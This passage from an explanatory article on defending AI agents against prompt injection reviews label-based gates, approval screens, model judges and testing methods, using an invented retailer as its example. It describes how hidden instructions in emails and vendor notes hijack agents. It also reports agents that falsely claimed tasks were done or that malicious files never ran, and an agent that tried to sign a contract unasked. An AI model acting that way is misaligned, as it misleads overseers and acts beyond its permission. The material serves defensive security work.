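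Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject run, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. At those rates, the retailer would pay $60 to $144 a day for 600 messages instead of $3 to $27. Its refunds follow a fixed template and need no replanning, so a simpler split would be enough for them. Dana's "please sort this out" would be hard for any of these systems because it leaves the whole task to the forwarded text. On three ReplanInject tasks of that kind, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks on Trident succeeded when someone approved every request.

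### Recovering from a blocked step

A blocked call can leave an agent stuck. It may try the same call again, or the developer may add an exception that is too broad. APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues describe, tells the agent which permitted steps could clear the block:

- Complete a missing requirement, such as opening an incident before closing it.
- Get approval from a person or program with the authority to give it. The approval covers one exact call and leaves the run's label unchanged.
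- Use an approved conversion, such as code that removes personal details from a document.
- Read the risky material in a temporary copy of the agent, called a child branch, so that the main run keeps its label.

Reading more trusted data can't clear a block, because it never raises the run's label.

Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent that has to read a public issue tracker and later change internal records. Reading the tracker directly would make the run untrusted and block those changes, so the agent starts a child branch to read it. The child may return only a ticket number, plus a severity and a component from fixed lists. Code checks the format and discards everything else the child read. When the agent later proposes a refund that needs a manager's approval, APPA reports which approval is missing, and the agent requests it for that refund alone.

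The child can still return a false ticket number or severity. Checking the format doesn't show that the answer is true, so the organisation has to decide whether to treat it as trusted. Discarding the child also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

APPA checks labels before a call and again when the result arrives. The first check has to include data that the call will read. For example, one test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside party in a single operation. The run's label may be harmless before that call, so APPA works out what the label would be after the read and blocks the call if the recipient isn't cleared.

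Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. They measured utility of 64.2% to 76.7% on AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark, and 87% to 91% on their own set of office tasks. When they removed the suggestions for clearing a block, GPT-5.6 Luna's utility on the office tasks fell to 35.0%. Removing child branches lowered it to 56.5%. Attacks still failed in both cases, so the recovery steps mainly help the agent finish its work.

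The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different attacks would be. APPA also did better than two FIDES setups on the office tasks, but the FIDES policies lacked several rules that those tasks required, such as one for the exact recipient, so the comparison reflects the policies more than the two systems.

### When the model handles the labels

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) shows how a privacy defence can fail when a model decides whether its rules apply. The paper tests a defence that instructs the model to check identities and obtain consent before sharing someone's data. The attacks used no prompt injection. Some presented the disclosure as ordinary shared work, so the model didn't recognise a request for information and never started the checks. Others inferred private facts from the agent's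 edits, or split the request and the disclosure between two channels.

These attacks leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks that the defence was built to stop. Shim and colleagues then moved enforcement into code that intercepts every outgoing tool call. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model, leakage from the attack that used shared work fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. Across all their tests, leakage was at most 3.3%. Utility was 72.4%, close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence.

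Their own system still uses a separate model to judge whether outgoing text reveals a protected record. That model doesn't see the attacker's conversation and can't skip the check. It can still judge wrongly, though, and the system's guarantee doesn't cover those errors.

In the published design of FIDES, ordinary code compares the labels and stops any call that fails the check. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, and their claim that it leaves policy enforcement to the model conflicts with this design. Their warning does apply to systems where a model assigns the labels or grants exceptions. APPA, for example, allows a model to act as the approver, within written limits on what it can approve.

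### False facts and other gaps

These systems control where data may go and which actions it may influence, but they can't tell whether the data is true. An email can make a quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary, and the agent may pass that summary on without breaking any rule. If a supplier's page gives the wrong delivery date, the retailer's agent can repeat it to a customer who is entitled to read it. The retailer has to check important facts against a better source, just as its refund rule checks the delivery company's record.

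Short answers can also do harm. One false "yes" may start a refund if the rules base the decision on that answer. *Trident* calls this branch steering. Limiting the planner to one bit prevents an attacker from inventing a new action, but the attacker can still choose the worse of two permitted ones.

Some information leaks through the agent's behaviour. The FIDES guarantee covers data that the agent copies into a call, but not what an observer can infer from which calls it makes. If the retailer's agent opens a supplier's page whenever a customer complains about a product, the supplier can count the complaints without reading them. Trident guarantees only integrity, so its agent can also leak information. When it accepts a meeting, for example, the sender learns that the user is free at that time.

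The guarantees also depend on correct labels and on every call passing through the check. If the retailer labelled the whole order record as level 3, including the delivery notes that customers write, an instruction in those notes would count as staff text and the formulas would give the wrong result every time.

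## Deciding the cases that fixed rules do not settle

Some requests are neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden, a common example being a first payment to a new supplier. A list of known payees blocks it, as in Kodathala's banking test, but companies sometimes have to pay new suppliers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a case that a payee list would miss. An invoice-processing agent notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

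The invented retailer has a similar case when a customer whose card is closed asks for the refund to go to a bank account. An honest customer needs this, but a thief who had broken into the customer's email account would send the same request.

The retailer can refuse the call and have someone start a new task, or it can ask a person or another model to approve the call. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which code applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and sends whatever is left to a person. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Coarse categories block harmless actions, and very fine ones are hard to maintain.

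### Refusing and starting a new task

In the Agent Access Model, a person can release a high-risk action only if the task's template already includes it. Anything else needs a new task. For the closed card, the retailer's agent could file a fixed form with the order number and the reason "card closed". Someone in finance then opens a new task, finds the customer's phone number in the retailer's records and calls to confirm the bank details. The new task does not use the original email, so instructions hidden in that email have no effect. The drawback is that the customer waits and the employee repeats some of the agent's work.

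Some refusals can be handled without a person. When an automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and asks a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends. Without such a limit, a hijacked agent could keep trying variations until one got through.

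### What an approval request should show

An approval request can look harmless because the evidence against it is in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some supplier invoices. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would violate the user's instruction.

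The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests in workflows like this one. Each volunteer saw one of four screens and made twelve decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
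| Also the user's original rule and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen displayed the user's rule word for word, with one sentence explaining that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. That sentence linked to the recorded steps behind it. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The gain from rearranging them may be due to chance, because only 20 people saw each screen. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

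A useful approval request therefore shows the exact action, the recipient, the data that will be sent out and where the original request came from. For the closed card, it might read: "Refund £34 for order 1042 to a bank account not on file. The account number comes from an email received today." Code should fill in these details from its own records, because a hijacked agent could describe the action misleadingly. The approval should cover only that exact call, and any change to the amount or account should require a new approval.

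Vague approval requests have already led to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A short command can run a long script that the reviewer never sees.

The request should go to someone who has authority over the money or data and can check the facts independently. The retailer's list of tools and data names an owner for each entry, so refunds to new accounts go to the finance manager or a named deputy. The customer can't approve the request, and the employee who forwarded it shouldn't, because an attacker may control that employee's account. If nobody answers in time, the code should refuse the tool call.

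An organisation should also check that its agent asks for approval when set to do so. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking because it had inferred permission from their request. The only stricter setting blocked the tool completely.

### Why people stop reading requests

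Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

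The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also ran the study to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. But the fall during a session fits what security researchers have long seen with other warnings. When nearly every request is harmless, reading each one seems like wasted effort.

People also turn off permission requests. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had let the agent act without asking. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

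People may pay more attention when asked to approve a whole plan than when asked about each action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read the plans, though many of the rejections probably mean that the user wanted a different approach, not that the plan was dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that use plan approval, and others that let the reviewer edit an action before approving it. Editing would let the finance manager correct the amount of a refund without refusing it.

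Reviewers can also fail because they trust the agent itself. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic office and technical tasks with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed an attack. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because they made it look careful. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and made the facts quick to check. For example, the retailer's request could link to the customer's record so that the manager can compare the account details in a few seconds.

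### The retailer's approval load

Suppose the retailer's agent grows to 1,000 tasks a day, and each approval takes 30 seconds. If 40% of the tasks need one approval each, the daily load is

1,000 × 0.40 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

If 3% need one, it is

1,000 × 0.03 × 30 seconds = 900 seconds, or 15 minutes.

Thirty seconds is a reasonable assumption for reading a request, since the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study ranged from 16 to 39 seconds, but it isn't enough time to investigate one. Staff need six minutes to check a large refund. At that rate, 400 approvals a day would take 40 hours, the work of five full-time employees, while 30 approvals would take three hours.

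The higher load also makes mistakes more likely. At 30 seconds each, one person would review 50 requests in the first 25 minutes, and Anthropic's testers caught almost no dangerous commands after that many. With 30 requests a day, nobody reaches that point. But the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so the retailer needs to improve the requests as well as reduce their number.

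### Planning for fewer approvals

An agent can ask for approval less often by choosing steps that don't need it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES, the Microsoft system that hides untrusted text from the planner. FIDES doesn't give its planner the security rules, so the planner encounters them only when a call fails. Prudentia gives its planner the rules for each tool and the run's current label, and requires it to justify any decision to read hidden text.

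Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which means marking it as trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing a consequential call. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, the run becomes untrusted and a person has to approve all ten calls, whereas endorsing the email first takes only one decision.

Kolluri and colleagues use two measures. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals needed across the tasks the agent completes. TCR@k is the share of all tasks completed with at most k approvals each, so TCR@0 is the share completed without any. They argue that earlier studies made label checks look worse than they are. Those studies allowed no approvals for agents with label checks, but compared them with agents that had no checks and could act freely. Many products without label checks stop for approval before every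 consequential call.

The table shows AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a test with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Those tasks were easy for this design because the agent could post a comment or upvote a post without reading anything strangers had written.

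These results are approval counts and don't measure how well people review what they approve. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a reviewer would stop every harmful call, which is hard to believe given the studies above. Endorsement also makes a mistake more serious, because if the reviewer misses an instruction hidden in the to-do email, the agent can follow it without asking again. The retailer could reasonably let staff endorse a short message that they can read in full, but not a long PDF.

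### Asking another model

A model judge is a second model that decides whether a tool call may run. Claude Code's judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text the agent has read or the agent's explanations. Text from a malicious web page and the agent's own reasoning therefore cannot reach the judge directly.

In Anthropic's first published results, this judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Asking an agent to tidy up a code change, for example, doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

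In the later study with hired testers, the judge blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. However, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. One reason was that edits to project files don't go through the judge. Clearly dangerous commands are an easier test than the in-between cases that an organisation would want a judge for.

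The retailer can't copy this design unchanged, because Claude Code's judge treats the user's messages as evidence of what the agent may do, and the retailer's "users" include anyone who sends an email. Michael and Roesner make the same point about customer service agents, which must not let a person's wishes determine that person's permissions. The retailer's judge should see the task template, the proposed call and the relevant records, but not the customer's story where possible.

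### Google's Beyond Zero

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a plan for judging every action that employees and agents take at Google. The plan builds on BeyondCorp, Google's 2014 design, under which being on the company network was no longer enough to be trusted. BeyondCorp controls who may open an application, and Beyond Zero extends that control to particular actions on particular documents or records.

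A fixed set of rules, the "floor", applies to every action. When the floor does not settle a case, a reasoning engine allows the action, denies it or issues a challenge, based on who is acting, what their work involves, what they have done recently and how sensitive the data is. Models prepare much of this information in advance from personnel records, project assignments and access logs, because there is little time to reason when a request arrives.

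A challenge might require the person to explain the request, touch a physical security key or get a manager's approval. If the risk looks serious, the system can impose a containment, which removes some or all of the person's access. Some containments last until the security team has investigated.

Valente and Zalewski illustrate this with SalesGenie, an imaginary agent that may read sales reports:

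1. An employee's request leads SalesGenie to query a confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp would allow this, because the agent, the employee and their devices all pass its checks.
2. The engine finds that the employee handles only financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other unrelated material. Usually only the strategy and finance teams read the document.
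3. A written rule requires a matching work assignment for data this sensitive. The employee has none, so the engine issues two challenges.
4. The employee must confirm that they intended the agent to read the document, and the team that owns it must approve.
5. If the employee fails the challenges and a slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system cuts off the employee's access.

The two challenges cover different problems. The employee can reveal that the agent is acting on its own, while the document's owners can stop an employee who is misusing it. The example also depends on an ordinary written rule about work assignments, although models help supply the facts the rule uses.

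Google has published no error rates for the system. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) report that early internal prototypes and deployments have improved the detection of access abuse, but they give no figures. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and notes that Google has not built all the components. Other critics object that a system that may answer the same request differently each time is hard to test and audit. Auditors can still test the rules in the fixed floor in the usual way, which answers part of this objection.

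### Checking calls against an intent graph

Another option is to send the judge only the calls that ordinary code has flagged. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested this approach in November. Before the agent reads anything, a model turns the user's request into an intent graph, a plan that lists the steps and their order, the tools each step may use and any limits on those tools' arguments. Code then checks each call against the graph in a few millionths of a second.

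Suppose a user asks who is invited to an event. The graph includes only calendar and contact lookups. If the agent follows an instruction in the event's description and tries to email an attacker, the code flags the call because sending email isn't in the graph. A reasoning model, called the guardian, reviews flagged calls. It receives the request, the graph and the agent's earlier calls, but not the text that tools returned.

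Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o on 76 tasks set aside for testing. Without the guardian, the full audit reduced attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%. It also flagged 25.0% of benign calls (those from runs with no attack) and at least one call in 40% of benign tasks. These figures are averages over three sets of graphs. On one of those sets, the guardian lowered the share of benign calls flagged from 26.5% to 17.5%.

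Shavit then exempted lookups of the user's own data, because an attack usually does no harm until the agent sends or changes something. The table below uses the same single set of graphs and counts an attack as successful if its first harmful call passes.

| Design | Attack success | Benign calls flagged | Benign tasks with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 3.0% | 26.5% | 40.8% |
| Full audit, lookups exempt, with guardian | 3.0% | 10.9% | 27.6% |
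| No order checks, lookups exempt, with guardian | 5.3% | 7.6% | 21.1% |

If the retailer's agent had the same rates and every flagged task went to a person, the full audit would produce about 400 reviews a day, and even the leanest design would produce about 210. The retailer would probably have fewer, because its templates cover a few repeated tasks while AgentDojo's requests vary widely.

The guardian didn't override any of the harmful calls in the last two designs, but Shavit tested no attacks written to fool it. Hiding tool results from the guardian doesn't fully remove the attacker's influence, because the agent may copy the attacker's words into a call's arguments, which the guardian reads. The replay also assumes that a blocked agent won't find another route. In a live pilot with a newer model, GPT-5.2, no attacks succeeded in 20 undefended runs, so the pilot couldn't show whether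 the audit helped.

AgentDojo includes a much simpler defence that did nearly as well, a filter that uses a model to choose the relevant tools before the agent starts. It held attack success to 6.5% without reducing utility. An organisation should try a short list of tools for each task before building a full graph.

### Better-informed decisions or smaller capabilities

Beyond Zero tries to give each decision more context. A supplier payment for a normal amount may look suspicious once the engine checks the employee's work history and finds no experience in purchasing. This approach can handle situations that nobody listed in advance and let unusual but legitimate work continue after a challenge.

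Silverlock's Agent Access Model instead reduces what the agent can do, so there is less to judge. Silverlock objects to relying on inferred intent because an attacker can shape that inference with the same text that misleads the agent. Some of Beyond Zero's evidence, such as personnel records, is hard for an outsider to change. But its engine also uses agents' prompts, plans and tool calls, and an injected instruction can influence the plans and calls.

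A weakness of smaller capabilities is that somebody has to know in advance what the task needs. For example, a template written for routine refunds also blocks a refund to an honest customer whose card has been closed.

The two approaches can be combined, as Silverlock acknowledges, if the judge works only within limits that ordinary code enforces. The judge may refuse a call or send it to a person, but it must never approve an operation, recipient or amount that those limits don't allow. OpenAI likewise advises against relying on a model's check alone to prevent anything that must not happen automatically. If an attacker fools the retailer's judge about an ordinary refund, the payment system's limits still cap the loss.

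In the closed-card case, the retailer gives the agent no operation for paying into a bank account. A judge can compare each request with the customer's order history and flag suspicious ones for the finance manager, who still phones the customer before making any payment.

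## Testing the boundaries and keeping them current

The invented retailer now has task templates, a policy gate, database limits and caps in its payment system. Any of these can contain a mistake that nobody sees in normal use. The retailer should therefore test them in this order, on a copy of its systems filled with made-up customers:

1. Send single calls to the gate and check each answer.
2. Attack the whole agent through each task source.
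3. Replace the model with a script that does whatever an attacker wants.

### Checking each rule alone

A tester can send calls straight to the gate, without a model, and compare the answers with the written policy. The most useful calls fall just on either side of a limit. Suppose a ticket concerns order 1042, which cost £60 and which the customer has returned. The retailer's list might begin like this:

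| Call | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Refund £50.00 on order 1042 | Allow |
| Refund £50.01 on order 1042 | Refuse |
| Refund £30 on order 1077, the same customer's other order | Refuse |
| Refund £30 on order 1042, after deleting the return record | Refuse |
| Refund £30 on order 1042, after £80 of other refunds to the customer that month | Refuse |

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check for the 97 legitimate tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces. At each step of a task, their program offers the defence some calls that the task needs and some that it doesn't, for a total of 10,471 tests. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a rent payment to the amount in the landlord's notice. Progent, the rule-based gate described earlier, allowed the correct payment of 1,200, but it would also have allowed the agent to set the rent to 0 or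 0.01. A simulated attack would reveal such a gap only if the attack happened to exploit it.

Sharma and colleagues report two scores. Leakage is the share of unneeded calls that the defence allows, weighted by harm, so that an irreversible payment to a stranger counts 27 times as much as an unneeded lookup. Sufficiency is the share of needed calls that it allows. A defence that refuses every call has a perfect leakage score of zero, so a low leakage score means little without the sufficiency score.

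### Attacking through each task source

Next, the tester plants instructions wherever an outsider could write. For the retailer, that includes emails, attachments, portal tickets, delivery notes and supplier pages. Past customer messages, with personal details removed, make better test material than a public benchmark because they resemble what the agent will read. The tester should also rewrite failed attacks, as a real attacker would. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, found that attacks which adapt to a defence are much harder to stop than fixed ones.

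A test like this can go wrong without producing an error. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark in which 39 of 43 attack texts never reached the agent. The program planted a text only if a description matched one of four exact phrases, but it counted every run as an attack. It also recorded a success whenever the agent used the attacker's chosen tool, even for the user's task. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by the arguments of each tool call, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

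The tester should therefore confirm that the agent read each planted text, and run each attack without defences first. An attack that does nothing against an unprotected agent can't show that a defence works. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) found that an attack meant to change a protected file had no effect even without defences, so they don't count its later failures as evidence of protection.

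### Replacing the model with an attacker

If the agent ignores a planted instruction, the harmful call never reaches the gate, so the test doesn't show how the gate would have handled it. A better-written email or a different model might produce that call later. Permissions exist for the case where the model obeys the attacker, so a test of permissions has to send the harmful call directly to the gate.

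Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, describes "assume-compromise" evaluation, in which the tester bypasses the model and sends harmful calls directly to the code that decides whether to run them. Safety instructions in the prompt have no effect in this test because they affect only the model. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a study of coding agents, also used scripted attacks, to examine enforcement failures separately from how reliably injections work.

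Alhindi's November 2026 study of seL4 shows how much the two kinds of test can differ. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what every other program can access. Alhindi ran AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks on it and gave each agent only the functions its task needed. The model, gpt-4o-mini, could still see the names of the other functions, so an injection could cause it to try them. Across 747 attacked runs, it tried to call functions the agent had not been given 2,095 times, and the kernel blocked every call. Attack success was 7%, compared with 48% when the agent had every function.

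The 7% still depended partly on the model, which sometimes ignored the injection or failed to carry it out. Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that did the user's task and, once the planted text appeared, made every call the attacker needed. With every function available, the script's attacks succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. With only the task's functions available, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks, and 67 (27%) got through. Testing only with a real model would have made the boundary look much stronger than it was.

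Every attack that got through used functions the task needed. For example, a task that pays a bill needs the payment function, and the kernel doesn't check who receives the money. Even 27% may be optimistic, because Alhindi took each task's functions from the benchmark's solutions. Someone who writes a template before seeing the task will probably grant more functions.

Other calculations of this kind also show that a list of permitted tools lets through a substantial share of attacks. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, such a list would have allowed 99 of 609 attacks, or 16%. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, calculates that a list of tools blocks 82.7% to 86.8% of 949 AgentDojo attacks, depending on the model that writes the policy. The engine's own rules, which also restrict arguments, block 93.2% to 95.2%. Some of the remaining attacks exploit requests to follow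 whatever a document says, and Dana's "please sort this out" has the same weakness.

### Forcing the attacker's call

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) tested a gate that tracks what an agent has already done. The gate sorts tools into action types, such as reading, writing and sending outside the organisation. It forbids certain combinations within a session, such as reading confidential data and then sending something out, and checks each action against the declared task.

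Muruaga used 609 AgentDojo pairs, each a user's task and an attack. The test program inserted the attacker's call right after the agent's first legitimate call, regardless of what the model would have done.

| Attacker's aim | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Send data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the workplace | 0% |
| Delete something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
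| Change a record or booking | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the gate. In 14 of them, the attacker's call was of a type the task also needed. Twelve of these created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment. The gate allowed them because it doesn't check the details of a permitted action. Rules on arguments, like those in the retailer's refund template, are the right fix for these attacks. The other four attacks deleted a file, and they succeeded because Muruaga had written no rule against reading and then deleting in the same session.

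One missing rule can matter far more than those four cases suggest. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, Muruaga's full set of rules stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When one forbidden combination was removed from the rules, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Even with every rule in place, 60.4% of InjecAgent's other attacks succeeded because they needed only a single permitted action.

The gate also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the calls that needed approval. Muruaga wrote the rules separately for each simulated workplace, and the test inserted the attack at only one point in the run. A real attacker could mix harmful calls with legitimate ones over many steps and learn from each refusal.

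The retailer can run a similar test on its spending limits, again with invented figures. It marks every test order as returned, because the limits have to hold even when the return records are wrong. A script then tries three £50 refunds for each of 30 customers, £4,500 in all. The £100 limit per customer should stop each customer's third refund, and the daily limit should stop the total at £2,500. The script should send some refunds at the same time, because two calls can both pass a check before the system has counted either. It should also try to read another customer's order, put a web address in a reply and change the customer number in the database session.

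### Measures to report together

A test report should include at least four figures:

- **Executed attacks:** the share of attacks in which a harmful call ran, which the tests of NOMOS counted separately from reported successes.
- **Utility without attack:** the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes on an ordinary day.
- **Utility under attack:** the same share when someone has planted instructions, which shows whether a stranger can stop the agent's work.
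- **Legitimate calls blocked:** the share of proper calls that the boundary refuses, which shows where lost utility comes from and how much work will reach staff.

Surapani and colleagues would also measure the delay and the burden on users.

Singh and Srinivasa's results show why one figure isn't enough. They tested a coding agent twice on each of 18 attacks and 12 legitimate tasks. They gave every run its own fake secret and looked for it at the servers that received the agent's requests, rather than relying on the defences' logs.

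| Defence | Harmful runs | Tasks done without attack | Tasks done under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 | 29 of 36 |
| Gate | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 | 26 of 36 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 | 24 of 36 |
| Gate and sandbox, with a program outside that delivers approved requests | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 36 |
| The same, with a check for lines copied from secret files | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 36 |

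The sandbox scored perfectly on preventing harm, but it failed every legitimate run that had to upload something. Having no defence scored as well as any defence on utility without attack, so neither measure is enough by itself. The gate approved requests by destination, so the agent could send a secret to an approved address. The check for copied lines missed two runs in which the agent sent the secret's value without the rest of its line.

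Defences with the same utility score can also differ in what they block. In a smaller test by the same researchers, every defence scored 2 out of 6 on strict utility, but one refused two legitimate calls and another refused ten.

Leakage alone also doesn't measure whether agents can still do legitimate work. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, leakage was 10.3% with Progent and 11.1% with AC4A, a system in which a model writes the permissions for each task. But agents completed 87.6% of legitimate tasks with Progent and only 50.5% with AC4A. Claude Code's automatic check had 30.1% leakage and refused at most 2.5% of the permitted calls it was tested on. It looks for destructive or out-of-bounds actions and isn't meant to limit each task to the minimum permissions it needs, so an organisation shouldn't use it as a substitute for task templates.

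### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that a clean result leaves plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 13.9% for 20 attacks without a success, as in Kodathala's banking test, and 0.49% for 609. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication estimate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of cases, if there are more than 30. For 609 cases, this also gives about 0.5%.

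Shaw found no successes in 43 attacks, for which a slightly more cautious formula gave an upper limit of 8.2% on the success rate. These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which benchmark pairs are not. The 609 AgentDojo pairs combine 97 user tasks with 26 attacker goals, and a gate that blocks a goal in one task will often block it in others. In the extreme case where only the 26 goals count as separate trials, a clean result would leave an upper bound of about 11%. *PACE* (2026), another study of limits on agents, groups attacks that share a task when it estimates uncertainty. It also doesn't combine attack success rates across benchmarks, because each defines success differently.

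Repeating a test helps only where the outcome can vary. Ordinary code returns the same result for the same call in the same circumstances, so sending a refused refund to the gate a thousand times adds almost nothing. The retailer should instead test the gate with more operations, limits and combinations, and repeat tests only on the model.

### Records that don't depend on the model

After launch, the retailer needs to know what its agent did, and the agent's own account is poor evidence. In Shaw's tests, the one successful attack on GPT-5.6 Terra sent data to the attacker, but the agent told the user only that the task was complete. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, the defences blocked four attempts to publish a report, but each time the agent claimed to have published it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied malicious files that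 take the place of trusted software components. One agent stated that such a file had never run, although the system's log showed 19 runs.

These cases are not rare. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of episodes of misaligned behaviour. Silverlock points out that an attacker can also shape the agent's report, because the text that steers the agent's actions is still in the model's context when it describes them.

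The gate, the databases, the payment system and the network should therefore write the log. Adapted from Silverlock's list, each of the retailer's records would hold:

- the run, its task template and its trust level at that moment
- the agent, and the person it was acting for
- the operation and its arguments, and whether it read, created, changed or deleted something
- the record or recipient involved, and how much data came back
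- the decision, the component that made it, and what happened next

Missing fields can make a log useless even if it lists every action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log entry that records that an agent queried a database but omits the query's arguments and results. An investigator would know that a query took place but not whose data the agent saw. Storing every result in full would create a second copy of customers' private data, so the retailer can store order numbers and row counts instead.

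Muruaga's gate writes its record before an action runs and refuses the action if it can't reach the log. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Deleting the newest entries goes undetected unless the organisation keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere. A record written in advance shows only that the gate allowed the action, so the payment system has to log whether the refund went through.

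### Reviewing rights

Permissions tend to accumulate when nobody reviews them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

The log shows the unused rights and repeated denials that the retailer already reviews. Silverlock proposes that a system use the log to suggest changes and that a person decide on each one. The system would suggest adding a right only if the same denial repeatedly coincides with failed work, the request fits the task's definition, and the data's owner supports it. Approved changes would apply only to future tasks.

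If a system added rights automatically after repeated denials, attackers could easily gain those rights by repeating a forbidden request until it looked like ordinary demand. The retailer's 60 refused refunds for missing items justified a new template, but 60 refused refunds to new bank accounts might come from one thief with 60 email addresses. The reviewer has to check who made the requests and whether they were genuine, as well as how many there were.

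### When to test again

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
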